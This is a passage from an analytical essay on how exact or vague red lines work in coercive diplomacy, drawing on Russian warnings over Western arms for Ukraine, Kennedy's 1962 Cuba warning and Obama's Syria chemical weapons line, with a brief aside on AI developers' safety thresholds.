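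Western governments followed the same course with other weapons, hesitating over each one and then sending it despite Russian warnings. Russia declared in May 2022 that supplying long-range systems would be intolerable, and its foreign minister later called the delivery of tanks and F-16 fighter jets an unacceptable escalation. Former president Dmitry Medvedev warned that an attack on Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, would bring "Judgment Day".

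| Western decision | Date | Months after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket launchers, with shorter-range rockets | June 2022 | 3 |
| Patriot air defense systems | December 2022 | 10 |
| British, German and American tanks | January 2023 | 11 |
| British Storm Shadow cruise missiles, able to reach Crimea | May 2023 | about 15 |
| F-16 fighter jets, starting with pilot training | May 2023 | about 15 |
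| American ATACMS ballistic missiles | September 2023 | 19 |
| Permission to fire ATACMS into Russia | November 2024 | 33 |

Stein calls the American method "learning by doing". The Biden administration sent Ukraine a slightly more powerful weapon, waited for Russia's reaction, and went further when the reaction was only verbal. It also set its own limits: American troops would not fight, and Ukraine promised not to use Western long-range weapons on Russian soil. By mid-2023 Russia had not attacked a NATO country or the supply convoys leaving NATO territory. Freedman (2024), in *Escalation, Red Lines, Risk and the Russo-Ukraine War*, found that each new system arrived after long delays and drew no particular response beyond what Russia would have done anyway to protect its forces. Russia did escalate in the fall of 2022, when it called up reservists, annexed four more Ukrainian provinces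 and bombed the power grid, but Freedman attributes this to its battlefield defeats.

Russia's clearest response to a crossing came late, in November 2024. That September Putin had made a new threat, which the Taipei Times (2024) described as an attempt to influence an American review of the ban on firing longer-range Western missiles into Russia. In November the United States lifted its restriction on ATACMS, and Ukraine began firing them into Russia. On November 21 Russia hit an industrial complex in Dnipro, Ukraine, with a new intermediate-range missile of a type better suited to nuclear warheads. Putin called it a "combat test". Baev (2024), in *Escalation Management*, judged that the strike had far more strategic resonance than material effect. The strike was still conventional, and it hit Ukraine rather than the countries that had supplied the missiles.

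Whether the warnings worked depends on how much the delays mattered. Stein judges that they failed to stop the United States from expanding its aid but limited how much it sent and how fast. She acknowledges that nobody can know what it would have sent without them, and she relies partly on conversations with officials who stressed the need for restraint toward a nuclear power. Training, maintenance and limited stocks also slowed some deliveries. A delay of months can matter a great deal in a war, and Freedman thinks undue caution left Ukraine without important capabilities when it had the initiative. Echevarria (2025), in *Weaponizing Risk*, argues more broadly that Western analysts have given Russian deterrence too little credit, and that NATO's responsible handling of the risk made Russia's task easier.

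Russia got this much from warnings that took little effort or risk. Giles (2023), in *Russian nuclear intimidation*, traces most of the Western alarm to statements by Russian leaders and television propagandists rather than to what the armed forces thought nuclear weapons were for. But the low risk also weakened the warnings. Schelling had described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatening side gives up some control, so that disaster could follow even if nobody chose it. Stein points out that Putin made no such threat. He took no warheads out of storage and kept full control, so each delivery that went unpunished gave Western governments more reason to think the next would be safe too.

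Russia became less vague when the danger seemed greatest. In October 2022 American intelligence learned that senior Russian commanders had discussed when they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, one designed for the battlefield. The top American general, Mark Milley, spoke at length by phone with his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, about the conditions for nuclear use. They reached an understanding that matched the narrow conditions in Russia's published doctrine. Stein thinks this eased tensions and made a Russian nuclear threat more believable if those conditions ever arose. The episode is a strong example in favor of exact lines, although the conversation was private and vague public threats continued.

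### Did the West cross Russia's lines?

Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British ambassador to Belarus, argued in *Putin Has No Red Lines* (New York Times, January 2023) that it is a mistake to ask what Russia's red lines are, because no particular Western act would automatically make Russia escalate. In his view, Russia weighs the risks of its options at each moment, and the West can influence that judgment by making escalation look riskier. His main example is the city of Kherson, which Ukraine retook in November 2022, six weeks after Putin had declared it part of Russia. Putin had promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said this was not a bluff, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

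Gould-Davies adds that fear of an opponent's red lines invites bluffing, because a government that gets concessions by calling something unacceptable will call more things unacceptable. Although he criticized Russia's lines as vague, he therefore recommended, in effect, that the West be vaguer about its own. He wanted the United States to stop announcing which weapons it would withhold from Ukraine, since such announcements encourage Russia to probe for further limits.

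Sinovets agrees that many of Russia's declared lines were tools of pressure that it never meant to enforce. But she thinks Russia also had real ones, and that the West had probably not crossed any of them by October 2023. NATO forces had stayed out of the fighting, and Russia had not faced what its leaders call strategic defeat, which Putin has taken to include the fall of the government and the breakup of the country. Some experts would add the loss of Crimea. In her view, the West's slow decisions on weapons kept it from getting close to these lines, although the decision to send ATACMS suggested that Russia's threats were becoming less effective.

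Her main evidence is that Russia would have escalated if the West had crossed a real line. This reasoning rules out finding a line that Russia failed to enforce, because any act that went unpunished is counted as not having crossed one. Gould-Davies has the opposite problem, because Russia's restraint over tanks and Kherson is weak evidence of how it would react to NATO troops or the loss of Crimea, neither of which happened. Events up to the end of 2024 fit both accounts.

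If Gould-Davies is right, a government deciding what to send next gains nothing by holding back, and doing so rewards the bluff. If Sinovets is right, at some point one more small step would bring disaster, and the government couldn't tell from the earlier steps that it was close. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat whom Stein quotes, warned that someone who advances in small steps toward a poorly drawn line will probably not know when they have crossed it.

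### Deciding afterward that nobody crossed

The Kremlin can use Sinovets's reasoning too. Whenever the West sends a weapon that Russia had called intolerable, Russian officials can say, or let others conclude, that the real line is somewhere else. The central objection to vague lines is that whoever drew the line can decide afterward that nobody crossed it, and the opponent knows this in advance. In the model, that knowledge lowers *q* from 0.8 to 0.6. Guzansky, who sees some merit in vagueness, also warns that a line can be too vague to be credible.

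Russia's territorial claims show how much such wording can leave open to interpretation. Russia says that Crimea and the four provinces it annexed in 2022 are part of its territory, though it has never fully occupied the four. Ukraine and its allies reject the claim. An attack on "Russian territory" could therefore mean a raid on Moscow or a Ukrainian advance through a village in one of the annexed provinces. Freedman asks how there can be a red line when nobody agrees where it is.

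Defenders of vagueness reply that the freedom to overlook a crossing is valuable in itself. If Putin had announced that the first Western tank in Ukraine would bring a nuclear strike, he would have had to choose in early 2023 between starting a nuclear war and publicly backing down. Because he had said nothing so definite, he could protest the tanks and do neither. Sinovets's NATO paper, *Fifty shades of red* (2023), finds that Russia's red lines tended to calm the conflict because they served to deter, even though their ambiguous language spread fear of nuclear war. The case for vagueness is strongest when carrying out the threat would be a catastrophe for everyone, and weaker when the threat is modest, such as closing a border.

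Some defenders of vague lines also dispute that an unpunished crossing exposes a bluff. The National Interest's *The Perils Of Escalation With Russia Are Still Very Real* argues that repeated provocations may build pressure on Russia's leaders until they act to restore their credibility. The Dnipro strike could be an early sign of this, or a way to look dangerous without taking much risk. But if the pressure builds unseen, the vague line has failed as a warning, because an opponent that cannot tell rising anger from a bluff has no reason to stop in time.

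Vagueness also works only if the listener believes the other side could act. Eurointelligence agreed with Macron about concealing one's limits but thought his attempt had failed, because it revealed only how divided Europe was over sending troops. Russia had a single leader and a large nuclear arsenal, so Western governments had to take even its vaguest warnings seriously.

The Russian warning that the West respected throughout, that NATO forces must not join the fighting, was also one of the clearest. Its clarity may have helped, but President Biden had made avoiding war with Russia a priority in October 2021, four months before the invasion. The warnings about weapons had no obvious stopping point, so Western governments could always try sending a slightly heavier vehicle or a weapon with a slightly longer range.

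## The case for an exact trigger and an open response

Russia made it clear that NATO forces must not fight in Ukraine, but it never said exactly what it would do if they did. This combined an exact trigger with an open response, which is the middle position between exact and vague lines.

Most of the arguments for exactness concern the trigger. The other side needs to know what it must not do, and a government finds it harder to deny a crossing that everyone can see. Altman found that states gain territory far more often by taking it than by threatening another state into handing it over. A state that plans to take something looks for gaps in what the red line forbids, and doubt about the punishment doesn't create such gaps. The wording of the trigger matters less where a coast or a settled border already makes the limit obvious.

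If a country specifies exactly how it will respond to a crossing, the other side knows the consequences and may decide to accept them. A threat to close the border to trade also commits the country to the same measure whether its neighbor is one soldier over the limit or 50,000.

In the model of the challenger, an open response can deter as well as a fixed one if the average penalty is the same. When the challenger knows the line is at 20 and faces an 80 percent chance of a 150-point penalty, it stops at the line, because crossing is worth −20 points on average. If the penalty is equally likely to be 50, 150 or 250 points, the average is still 150 and the challenger still stops. A cautious challenger would worry most about the 250-point penalty. But if the challenger comes to believe that the penalty will never be more than 50 points, crossing is worth 60 points on average, so the challenger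 crosses.

The North Atlantic Treaty has combined an exact trigger with an open response since 1949. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and Article 6 defines the area precisely, leaving out Hawaii. Yet each member promises only "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force. The Soviet Union never attacked a member, although American troops and nuclear weapons in Europe probably did more to prevent that than the treaty's wording. Members have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and their help included radar planes that patrolled American skies. The trigger has become less exact, since members can disagree about whether a cyberattack is an armed attack.

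Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, distinguishes vagueness about the trigger from vagueness about the response and argues only that a government should avoid being vague about both at once.

### Drafting Kennedy's warning

The most detailed evidence comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Altman identified eleven red lines in the crisis and studied them through declassified material, including White House recordings, American memoranda and Soviet cables. Altman used process tracing, which means following events step by step to see whether leaders acted as a theory predicts and for the reasons it gives. Altman concluded that two common beliefs need qualifying: that a government loses credibility when it leaves a crossing unpunished, and that deterrence requires an unambiguous line. Governments in the crisis often did best by making a clear demand and staying vague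 about the consequences.

The drafting of President Kennedy's September 4 warning shows how officials arrived at such wording. American reconnaissance had just found Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy wanted to tell the public what the United States would not accept. He secretly recorded the two meetings at which his advisers worked on the text. The transcripts, which follow that of the *Meeting on U-2 Incident* earlier that day, show the advisers disagreeing about how specific to be.

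The State Department drafted a warning to the Soviet Union against giving Cuba "a significant offensive capability". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara objected that Cuba already had 16 MiG fighters, which could count as offensive. Attorney General Robert Kennedy wanted to name surface-to-surface missiles. He expected the Soviet Union to send them eventually and thought an explicit warning would make that much harder. Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred general language. He thought that naming nuclear weapons might cause an unjustified panic, and that a general warning would make it easier for the Soviet Union to hold back without losing prestige.

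By late afternoon the group had moved toward a specific trigger. The president cut a reference to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas, because people would argue endlessly about what violated it. He suggested ground-to-ground missiles as the test. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought that was strong enough. He said he didn't know what an "offensive weapon" was, and that someone might say tanks were.

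The advisers were much less willing to say what the United States would do. McNamara warned that Congress and the public could use a firm statement to pressure the president unless the government had already agreed on a plan. Rusk pointed out that any action would depend on events elsewhere in the world, and Kennedy expected the Soviet Union to respond to a blockade of Cuba by blockading West Berlin. National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy didn't even want to promise to confine Cuba's weapons to the island, since the president might then have to stop Cuban patrol boats from entering international waters. Rusk came up with the formula that survived, which was that if Soviet aid went beyond defensive weapons, "the greatest questions would arise".

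In the published statement, Kennedy said the United States had not found organized combat forces from the Soviet bloc, Russian bases, offensive ground-to-ground missiles or "other significant offensive capability" in Cuba. If that changed, he said, "the gravest issues would arise". JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962* reproduces the statement, and Real Time 1960s' *JFK* also quotes the last phrase.

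### What happened to the lines

Kennedy's red line did not keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Khrushchev had decided to send them months earlier, and they were already on their way when Kennedy spoke. Within days of the warning, Khrushchev approved sending short-range nuclear weapons as well. An exact warning in the spring might have done more, but by September Khrushchev would have had to reverse the operation to comply.

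The wording mattered more after an American plane photographed the missile sites on October 14. Kennedy had specifically warned against missiles, so he could hardly pretend that nobody had crossed his line. He told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that missiles in Cuba didn't matter, but that doing nothing now would increase the risks. Because he had not said how he would respond, he could spend most of a week comparing an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade before choosing the blockade.

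The line against combat forces carried the same open-ended threat, and the United States did little to enforce it. About 41,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times the American estimate. Most eventually left, but Altman attributes this more to Moscow's worsening relations with Fidel Castro than to American threats.

The catch-all phrase about "other" offensive capability caused the sort of argument Dillon had predicted. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles, but the two governments spent another three weeks disputing whether Il-28 bombers were offensive weapons too. The Soviet Union agreed on November 20 to remove them.

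Altman's other main finding is that the days just after a crossing are a "window of credibility", when the government that drew the line can offer restraint in return for a concession. The violator knows it has given that government a reason to retaliate but doesn't yet know whether retaliation is coming. If the government waits too long, the violator will conclude that it has got away with the crossing.

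When Soviet leaders learned on October 22 that Kennedy was about to speak on television, they feared an attack on Cuba. They soon ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back, and six days after the speech they agreed to withdraw the missiles. Fear contributed to that decision, as did Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and his secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. Syria also made a concession after a violation when it agreed in 2013 to give up its chemical weapons. But if a government repeatedly accepts concessions instead of punishing violations, its opponents may learn to cross its red lines first and bargain afterward.

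### Evidence from sanctions threats

Altman also cites a much larger body of evidence, which covers threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000. Of these threats, 74 percent were specific about the demand, but only 47 percent were specific about the consequence. Threats with a specific demand succeeded more often than the rest.

These figures fit the case for an exact trigger and an open response, but they are only suggestive. A government may find it easier to be specific when it wants something small, such as the repeal of one tariff, and small demands are easier to meet. The 47 percent measures how often governments named the penalty, not whether naming it helped.

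Another finding from sanctions research is less favorable to an open response. According to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, Bapat and colleagues found in 2013 that threats of severe costs were far more effective. A threat can be severe without being specific, but a target that has to guess the costs may underestimate them.

### Open responses that turn out small

A government that has not said what it will do can do very little and still claim to have responded. On February 28, 2014, as Russian forces were taking control of Crimea, President Obama warned of "costs" for any military intervention in Ukraine. The first penalties were mainly visa bans and asset freezes on individuals, and Russia annexed Crimea in March. In the model's terms, the challenger had good reason to expect a penalty nearer 50 than 250.

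President Biden tried to make a similar warning stronger in January 2022. He had carelessly suggested that a "minor incursion" into Ukraine might bring a milder response, so he made the trigger exact by saying that any movement of assembled Russian units across the border would be an invasion. He promised severe economic sanctions without listing them all, and he had already ruled out sending American troops to fight. Altman and Powers advised against imposing sanctions in advance, because Russia would then have less to lose by invading. They wanted the administration to make clear that sanctions would be as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light as possible if it didn't. Russia invaded three weeks later. Better wording cannot make a threat sufficient if the other side wants the prize enough to accept the penalty it expects.

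### The commitment trap

A government can leave its response open and still frighten an adversary by hinting at something extreme. American officials used this approach, called "calculated ambiguity", to deter chemical and biological attacks in the 1990s. Defense Secretary William Perry said in 1996 that the response to a chemical attack would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating", but declined to give details. The United States had given up its own chemical and biological weapons, so supporters of the policy thought only the possibility of nuclear retaliation was frightening enough.

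Sagan (2000) argues in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* that hinting at nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack creates a "commitment trap". If an enemy used chemical weapons despite the warning, the president would feel compelled to answer with nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for keeping commitments. That pressure makes the threat believable, but it makes nuclear war more likely if deterrence fails. Sagan adds that deterrence can fail by accident, for example if an officer fires chemical weapons without permission.

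The trap can outweigh the benefit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without a nuclear hint, the chance of a chemical attack is 10 percent, and the chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons is 2 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.2 percent. Now suppose the hint halves the chance of an attack to 5 percent but raises the chance of nuclear retaliation, if one occurs, to 30 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use rises to 1.5 percent, which is 7.5 times as high.

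Tertrais doubts that the trap exists. In a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he asks why a president would feel trapped when nobody had promised a nuclear response, and he cannot believe that one would make so grave a decision to protect a reputation. The 1991 Gulf War gives him some support. President George H. W. Bush publicly left open the possibility of nuclear retaliation against Iraq after privately ruling it out, so the hint had not changed what he planned to do. But Iraq didn't use chemical weapons in that war, so nobody learned whether he would have kept to that decision under pressure. Sagan finds no clear evidence that the nuclear hints deterred Iraq. He adds that memoirs later revealed Bush's decision, which may tempt future officials to make more explicit threats so that they don't seem to be bluffing again.

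The size of the trap probably depends on how strong the hint is. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned that Russia would face "catastrophic" consequences if it used nuclear weapons, and deliberately did not say what they would be. Citing press reports and conversations with officials, Young (2022) wrote in *Putin's Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* that Biden very much wanted to avoid a nuclear response. A heavy conventional strike would have fulfilled Sullivan's warning. Sagan had recommended threatening such a strike in response to chemical or biological attacks, which would narrow the open response while leaving more than one option.

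### How far one crisis can be generalized

The same few leaders drew, crossed or enforced all eleven red lines of 1962 within a few months, so the cases are not independent tests. Altman suggests that fear of nuclear war may lead governments to draw fewer or vaguer lines, enforce them less aggressively and word them more carefully. The pattern in Cuba could therefore be weaker in a dispute with little risk of nuclear war, such as one over fishing rights.

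Even nuclear powers sometimes chose to state their response in advance. On October 22, Kennedy specified both the trigger and the response when he warned of full retaliation for any missile launched from Cuba. *Threading the Needle* (2025) recounts that during the Berlin crises, Khrushchev told the American envoy John McCloy that the Soviet Union would answer one new division in Germany with two. Khrushchev's threat was believable partly because it was modest, and Kennedy's concerned an attack so extreme that he had little reason to keep lesser responses open. An open response is more useful between those extremes, when a government means to act but cannot yet tell which action will be wise.

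An AI developer can do the opposite in its safety framework by pairing a loosely described trigger with a firm response. OpenAI did this when it promised to halt development at a threshold it described only in words. This is compatible with Tertrais's advice because only the trigger is vague, but the developer itself judges whether it has reached the threshold.

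## Syria, 2012–2013: a line unclear in both trigger and response

President Obama's warning to Syria in August 2012 was vague about both the trigger and the response, the combination that Tertrais advises governments to avoid. A year later, Syrian government forces killed many hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent, and the United States did not strike. Some people think the vague warning encouraged Bashar al-Assad's government to try chemical weapons. Others think Assad, who was fighting to stay in power, would have used them whatever Obama said.

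### What Obama said

The Syrian civil war began in March 2011, and that August Obama called on Assad to step down. Syria had a large stock of chemical weapons and had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In mid-2012 American intelligence agencies reported that the Syrian army was moving some of these weapons. Robert Ford, the ambassador to Syria at the time, writes in *Obama's hesitation in Syria* that officials in Washington worried that the army might use the weapons because it was losing ground in the north and east, and that extremist groups might capture them.

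Officials met over the weekend of August 18–19 and decided that the president should address the subject in public. The words "red line" were not in the plan and surprised some of Obama's advisers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Where the red line came from*, which cites New York Times reporting. On Monday, August 20, a reporter asked whether Obama envisioned using the American military, if only to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, Obama said that "a red line for us" was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and added, "That would change my calculus."

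"A whole bunch" could mean dozens of shells or a large part of the arsenal, and it seemed to allow a few shells. ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* pointed out a year later that the phrase might also refer to several attacks rather than a single large one.

"Moving around or being utilized" covers two different acts. An army that moves its weapons to a better-guarded depot may be reducing the danger, yet on a literal reading it has crossed the line. In late September, within six weeks of the warning, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that Syria had moved some of its chemical weapons, apparently to secure them. The United States did nothing, which was sensible but meant that movement alone no longer triggered a response.

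The response was even vaguer, since a president can redo a calculation and reach the same decision. When the reporter followed up a minute later, Obama spoke of "enormous consequences" for any "movement on the chemical weapons front or the use of chemical weapons". This wording left out "a whole bunch" and made the threat sound much more serious. Syrian officials reading the transcript could therefore find two versions of both the trigger and the response in one exchange.

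Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy specialist, observed in *Deterring Syria's CW* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that everyone assumed Obama meant conventional military force, although he had not said so. Nobody suspected a nuclear threat, whereas reporters had suspected one when Perry refused to rule anything out in the 1990s. Lewis concluded that people "listen to the music, not the words". If Assad listened in the same way, more careful wording might have made little difference.

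Less is known about what American officials told Syria in private. Obama said the United States had communicated the line "in no uncertain terms" to every player in the region, and the White House later said it had conveyed the line to the Assad government publicly and privately. Neither statement revealed what the private messages threatened.

In January 2013, the New York Times reported an episode in which private warnings seemed to work. In late November 2012, Israeli commanders saw signs that Syrian troops were mixing chemicals, probably sarin, and loading them into bombs. Obama warned Assad on December 3 that there would be "consequences" for using the weapons, while the United States, Russia and several other governments sent private messages. The preparations stopped within about a week. But *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend 2019), the most comprehensive record of chemical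 weapons use in the war, lists the first attack on December 23, in Homs.

### A line that kept moving

More reports of small attacks followed in the spring of 2013, from Khan al-Assal near Aleppo and from Saraqeb in Idlib province. In National Security Council meetings that Ford attended, members said that attacks with only a few casualties did not cross the red line, but nobody there knew how many casualties would. American experts also warned that the opposition could have tampered with victims' blood samples, so they wanted international investigators to visit the sites. The Syrian government, with Russian support, refused for months to let them in.

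On April 25 the White House wrote to Senators John McCain and Carl Levin that American intelligence agencies believed "with varying degrees of confidence" that Syria had used sarin on a "small scale", as Brookings' *Is Obama's Red Line a Green Light?* reported. The letter also restated the line as the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorist groups, according to the text that Farley (2013) reproduces in *Obama's Blurry Red Line*. This version dropped the earlier phrase "a whole bunch" and replaced movement of any kind with transfer to terrorists.

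This wording made the trigger more exact. But on a call with reporters the same day, an official said the line was "when we firmly establish that there has been chemical weapons use". The trigger was now American proof of an attack rather than the attack itself. Syria could delay that proof by keeping inspectors out, and the White House could delay it by asking for more evidence. When reporters asked Obama about the red line the next day, he said the intelligence did not show when or how the weapons had been used, according to a Washington Examiner transcript.

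| Date | Speaker | What would cross the line | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2012 | Obama | "A whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving or in use; then any movement or use | A changed "calculus"; "enormous consequences" |
| August 21, 2012 | White House spokesman | "Use or proliferation" | Nothing specific; it would be "a grave mistake" |
| December 3, 2012 | Obama | Use | "Consequences" |
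| April 25, 2013 | White House letter and press call | Use, or transfer to terrorists, once firmly established | Nothing specific |
| April 30, 2013 | Obama | Use | It would be "a game-changer" |
| June 13, 2013 | White House official | Use, which the United States now considered proved | More aid to the rebels |
| September 4, 2013 | Obama | Use, which "the world" had forbidden | A limited strike, if Congress agreed |

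In the June statement, Ben Rhodes, a national security official close to Obama, announced that Syria had used sarin several times and that an estimated 100 to 150 people had died. Rhodes added that the president had said such use "would change his calculus, and it has". He said the United States would increase its support for the rebels' Supreme Military Council. Ford describes this increase as the start of an unsuccessful program of lethal aid. Eoyang and Peritz (2013) note in *Syria "Red Line" Chronology* that the administration took no punitive action directly against Assad's forces.

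By the summer of 2013, Assad had some evidence about both what would trigger a response and what that response would be. Six months of small attacks had led to arguments over proof, then a promise of more help to rebels whom other governments were already arming. In the model of the vague line, a challenger learns in this way, by taking small steps and watching the reaction.

### Ghouta and the retreat from a strike

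Early on August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Eastern Ghouta and Moadamiya, rebel-held areas outside Damascus. Three hospitals supported by Doctors Without Borders received about 3,600 patients in less than three hours, of whom 355 reportedly died. In *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2013), Obama said the American government estimated that the whole attack had killed well over 1,000 people, including hundreds of children. Even the 355 reported deaths were more than twice the total Rhodes had given for all earlier attacks.

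Assad denied responsibility. Obama moved warships toward Syria and reviewed target lists, but support for a strike was weak. On August 29, the British Parliament voted against taking part. By the next day, 140 members of Congress had signed a letter insisting that Obama needed congressional authorization. The Century Foundation cites a Reuters poll in which 60 percent of American voters opposed a strike and 9 percent supported one.

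These numbers are hard to reconcile with the theory of audience costs, since Obama had made the threat on television and most voters did not want him to carry it out.

On Saturday, August 31, Ford went to the State Department expecting to help explain American air strikes to governments around the world. Instead, Obama announced that Congress should vote first. Ford and Secretary of State John Kerry then tried to persuade members, which Ford found impossible. They had to argue that the strikes would hurt Assad enough to deter another attack, while assuring a public weary of the Iraq war that the operation would be short and limited. Kerry promised an "unbelievably small" effort. By the second week of September, White House staff expected no more than a quarter of the House to support the strikes. Neither the full House nor the full Senate voted.

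At a press conference in London, a reporter asked Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid a strike. Kerry said that Assad could hand over every chemical weapon within a week, "but he isn't about to do it". Within about an hour and a half, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called to propose working on such a handover. Obama and Vladimir Putin had already discussed the idea before Kerry's remark. On September 9 Obama postponed the strikes, and on September 14, 24 days after the attack, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention a month later.

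The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, then oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,200 metric tons of chemical weapons material during a civil war. Ships took the material abroad, and by August 2014 the declared stocks were gone. The Pentagon had estimated that bombing would eliminate only 25 to 30 percent of the arsenal.

### What happened once the limit was exact

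The agreement also replaced Obama's vague trigger with an exact one. In Resolution 2118, adopted unanimously on September 27, 2013, the UN Security Council decided to impose measures against "any use of chemical weapons by anyone" in Syria. This trigger was as clear as Schelling's "no gas". The response was still open, because the measures could range from economic sanctions to military force. Imposing them would also require another Council decision, which Russia could veto.

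On April 11, 2014, activists in the village of Kafr Zita reported that a military helicopter had dropped poison gas. The gas was chlorine, which many countries use to purify water. It is cheap, easy to obtain and far less lethal than sarin, and the OPCW had not considered it part of Syria's weapons program. Using it to harm people still counts as a chemical attack under the convention. Assad could hand over the sarin on schedule and still gas villages with chlorine, attacks that were harder to prove and less likely to make headlines.

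Outside attention seems to have had some effect. The OPCW set up a mission in late April to investigate reports of chlorine use, and the reports fell sharply in May, June and July. They rose again in August, when the destruction of the declared stocks was completed. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible, so in August 2015 the Security Council created a joint panel to do that. When the panel blamed Syrian forces, Russia blocked any punishment, and in November 2017 it vetoed the panel's renewal.

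On April 4, 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Days earlier, President Trump's ambassador to the United Nations had said that removing Assad was no longer an American priority. Trump responded to the attack within three days by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, a chlorine attack killed at least 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France launched a larger strike. American intelligence concluded that Syria used chlorine again in May 2019.

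These two strikes are the closest available test of the strikes Obama called off. In September 2013, the defense analyst Stephen Biddle (2013) described to a House committee the common argument that a limited attack could convince Assad that using chemical weapons would do him more harm than good. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, argued a decade later that a strike could easily have had no effect on Assad's calculation. Ford urged Kerry to support strikes in 2013 but later conceded that Obama was right about how hard it would have been to deter Assad with them. He cited the strike on the air base, which did not prevent the Douma attack. However, the attacks in Douma and in 2019 used chlorine rather than sarin. Trump's strikes may have deterred Assad from using sarin, the more lethal weapon, or Syria may have had little sarin left.

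Schneider and Lütkefend, of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018 and judged 336 of them credible. They attributed about 98 percent of those 336 to Assad's forces and the rest to the Islamic State. By May 2020, GPPi had substantiated 349 of 519 reported attacks.

About 90 percent of the 336 attacks came after August 2013, but so did most of the war, so that share doesn't show that attacks surged once Assad had escaped punishment, as critics of Obama's decision can imply. There were about 34 attacks in the first eight months of the data, or roughly four a month, and about 302 in the following 55 months, or between five and six a month. Reporting was patchier in the early period, so the real increase may have been smaller. An exact ban on "any use" does not appear to have made attacks rarer.

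The change to chlorine coincided with far fewer deaths. Chlorine was used in at least 89 percent of the attacks, and medical workers and first responders counted 188 people killed directly by it and more than 5,000 injured. Sarin killed several times as many people in one morning at Ghouta. Obama's defenders credit the disarmament deal. Ford disagrees and thinks Assad needed chemical weapons less after the Russian air force joined the war in 2015. Both could be true, but the change to chlorine began in the spring of 2014, more than a year before Russia intervened.

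Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in May 2026 an OPCW team working with the new government found undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) reports that more than 100 sites may have links to the program, beyond the 26 previously known. The OPCW verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs, and in early November its inspectors identified what they believe to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

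The figure of 1,200 tons was exact only for what Syria had declared. Inspectors could weigh the declared stocks but could not confirm that Syria had declared everything. Iraq had exploited the same weakness before 1991.

### Three readings of the same events

Advocates of exact lines emphasize the eight months before Ghouta, when Assad's forces used small amounts of gas and the White House debated how much was too much. A far larger attack followed. A Brookings commentary from the spring of 2013 offers some support for this reading from inside Damascus, based on a few well-connected Syrians who often spoke with current and former security officers. They said the regime planned to use gas in areas of 1 to 1.5 square kilometers that most civilians had fled, partly to avoid American attention, and that it felt Obama's red line "had to be tested".

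The same testimony weakens the claim that the warning caused the attacks. Syrian scientists had been experimenting with these mixtures for more than a year by then, so the work began before Obama spoke. The vague trigger may still have influenced how much gas the regime used and where. Ghouta also fits poorly with the idea that the regime was testing the line in small steps, because it killed many hundreds of people in a morning, after earlier attacks had killed perhaps 150 in all.

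Advocates of vagueness think Obama's mistake was to name a line at all. Ford was shocked to hear the phrase "red line", because the State Department had avoided drawing red lines in Syria to protect American credibility. If Obama hadn't used the phrase, he could have condemned the early attacks, armed the rebels or done nothing, and nobody could have accused him of breaking a promise. The rest of his wording was vague enough to allow a small response in June 2013. That vagueness no longer helped after Ghouta, because nobody could argue that an attack on that scale was less than "a whole bunch".

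On September 4 Obama tried to disown the threat, saying, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line." Farley grants that treaties had long banned chemical weapons but notes that none authorized a country to enforce the ban militarily on its own. Obama had added the threat of unilateral force himself by using the phrase in answer to a question about military action. Still, silence in 2012 probably would not have spared him a crisis. An attack that killed more than 1,000 people would have brought demands for a strike anyway, and Obama was uncomfortable with leaving it unpunished.

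Those who favor an exact trigger and an open response can argue that the United States tried neither until late in the crisis. They can also claim the success of September 2013 as support. Obama had never explicitly promised a strike, which left him room to forgo one in exchange for Syria's declared arsenal. This fits Altman's finding that the days after a violation are a good time to demand a concession. The demand was also precise. Syria had to list its weapons within a week, and they had to be destroyed by mid-2014.

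But Resolution 2118 also had an exact trigger and an open response, and it failed to stop the chlorine attacks. It allowed the Security Council to do nothing, and Russia, Assad's main ally, could veto any action. In practice, Western governments enforced a different line from the one in the resolution. Quillen (2026), in a review of the book *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, observes that Assad's repeated use of chlorine drew little international reaction and left him to guess where the line was. Until the Douma attack, only the use of sarin carried a serious risk of a military strike against Syria.

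### Interests, power and reputation

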